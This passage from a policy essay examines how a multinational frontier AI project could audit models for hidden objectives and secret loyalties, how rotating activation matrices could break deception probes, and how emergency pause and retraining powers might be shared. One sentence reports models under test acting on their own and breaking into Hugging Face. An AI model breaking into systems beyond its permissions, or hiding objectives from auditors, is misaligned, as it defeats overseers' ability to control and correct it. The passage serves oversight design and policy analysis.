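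- In searches for hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to one member, they compare the model's internal activity with its training data and its answers.

In 2023 Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to show how easily a model loses its safeguards, which testers could not have measured just by asking questions. A year later, Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than a model's answers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarise that paper's reasons in a 2026 report for RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*: testers can only try a limited number of questions, their choice of questions biases the results, and they may misunderstand what caused an answer.

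More recent experiments support this only in part. Teams with access to the model's weights did better in Anthropic's 2025 test for hidden objectives, but the most useful tools in *AuditBench* worked only by questioning the model. A project that didn't allow white-box research would still catch some problems, but would have more difficulty ruling out those a skilled engineer had hidden.

Security rules can greatly slow this research without forbidding it. Thiergart and colleagues would confine interpretability and fine-tuning to the weight enclaves, ban interactive coding there, and require the staff to test and sign every program before it runs. Interpretability researchers often work by trial and error, changing a few lines of code after each result. On an ordinary machine, 15 ten-minute attempts would fit in an afternoon. If every change took a day to approve, they would take three working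 weeks.

### Measuring something that keeps moving

The random matrices that Long and colleagues use to protect split models from theft would cause another problem. The matrices don't affect the model's answers, but changing them alters how the activations that cross a boundary are expressed.

Suppose two numbers cross the boundary, and researchers have trained a tool to recognise deception by a high first number. A deceptive answer produces the activations (3, 1), so the tool reads 3. The next change rotates every pair by 90 degrees, and the same answer now produces (1, −3). The next part of the model has been adjusted for the rotation, but the tool still reads the first number, which is now 1.

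This would disrupt some safety tools, though that is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result. It would not affect every tool, because the matrices cancel out at some points inside each part, leaving the activations there unchanged.

The project could update the tool together with the weights, using the same matrix. But if the tool tracks many different patterns, anyone who saw it before and after a change could calculate the matrix, so the members would have to guard such tools as carefully as the weights. It seems simpler to stop the changes for an agreed period and let the researchers work at a guarded site.

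### Rooms, remote access and small copies

Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. They consider permission to alter a model's internals the most dangerous, because an evaluator could insert a hidden behaviour or remove its safeguards. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental leaks. Asking the model questions is among the least risky kinds of access, though it still allows distillation. Google supported the work. The ratings don't cover government evaluators, who would do much of the testing in a joint project and might have their own reasons to steal the model.

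A joint project could apply the recommended controls, which include secure enclaves, session logs, access that expires automatically, and environments from which users can't export data.

Secure rooms would allow almost any kind of research. Scientists from every member would work at the guarded site, two or more at a time, and take out only approved results. But space would be limited, and the host could shut foreigners out with an order like the American one of June 2026. A second site in another country would reduce this risk, but it would need its own readable copy of the weights.

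With remote access, researchers could send programs to the site, which would run them next to the weights and return the results. The programs would have to do the analysis there and return only summaries, because the raw activations would be too large to send out. A model with 100 layers that passes 8,192 two-byte numbers from each layer to the next produces about 1.6 megabytes of activations per token. A million tokens would produce 1.6 terabytes, slightly more than the whole file for Kimi K3. Sending out that much would defeat the limit on outgoing data, and a thief could use the activations to train replacements for missing layers.

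The most convenient option would be for the project to train a much smaller model with similar methods and give it to approved laboratories, which could open and alter it freely. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies would not require direct access to the full frontier model's weights. But a small model may lack the behaviour that makes the large one dangerous. The project should also expect the small model to leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

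These methods work best together. Researchers could make 12 of their 15 attempts on a small copy and the last three on the full model by remote access, which would cut the wait for approvals from 15 days to three. They could save the secure rooms for fine-tuning tests and for results that nobody understands.

### More people checking

Joint custody could also improve safety research, because evaluators from several states would have a right to see the model. Outside evaluators have already usefully disagreed with a company's own assessment. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on private data. METR agreed that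 the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Evaluators from different countries might also notice different problems. If each of three teams had a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the teams used the same tests. The teams could share findings within the project and divide the work, with one testing for biological risks while another looked for hidden loyalties.

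Evaluators would also have more time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. The members could write a minimum testing period into the treaty, which no company could shorten to beat a rival. Evaluators could also be more confident that the version they had tested was still in use, since the host could not officially retrain the model without the other members' consent.

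### Who may stop the model, and who may change it?

When evaluators find something dangerous, the rule that protects the model from secret changes can delay the fix. Suppose a test on Friday evening shows that the model will help anyone design a pathogen. The engineers know how to fix it, but changing the weights requires the consent of six of the nine founders, and two of the governments don't answer until Monday. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a caution from NIST, the American standards agency, that organisations should consider the risks of two-person approval when public safety requires an immediate response.

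Emergencies can also begin inside the project. Axios reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing acted on their own and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Five days would be far too long to wait for a vote in a case like that.

The members can solve much of this by making it easier to stop the model than to change it. Stopping the model does harm if hospitals depend on it, but the members can restart it. Somebody who can change the weights might remove the safeguards or add a secret loyalty, and the others might never notice. Forethought's plan similarly sets a stricter rule for decrypting the weights than for using its kill switches.

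A project with nine founders might set its emergency powers like this:

| Step | Who could order it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the model for up to 48 hours | Any one founder, twice a year | A founder uses it as a threat |
| Keep it stopped for longer | Four founders | Members lose a service they need |
| Return to an earlier approved version | Three founders | Old faults come back |
| Add a filter that blocks certain requests, for one week | The host and one other founder | They block another member's requests |
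| Retrain the weights | Six founders | A hidden loyalty |

The limit on pauses means that all nine founders together could stop the model for at most 36 days a year, and essential services could switch to the previous version during a pause. A filter can block dangerous requests without changing the weights, which often allows enough time for a proper repair. Anthropic's new classifier did this for the technique that worried the US Government in June.

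Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about a project run by the US Government alone, would also let both the technical staff and the leadership trigger an emergency pause. A board of experts would have to approve the training of new models and any expansion of what existing models may do. Staff who work with the model every day will usually see a problem first, and in a joint project some of them should come from outside the host country.

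Governments can respond quickly if somebody prepares. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of CRITIC, which the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Nine governments would still need time to agree on what to do, so each should have an official on call with the authority to vote. Any warning should also reach all the members at the same moment, because a host that heard first could use the extra hours to copy the weights or hide what had gone wrong.
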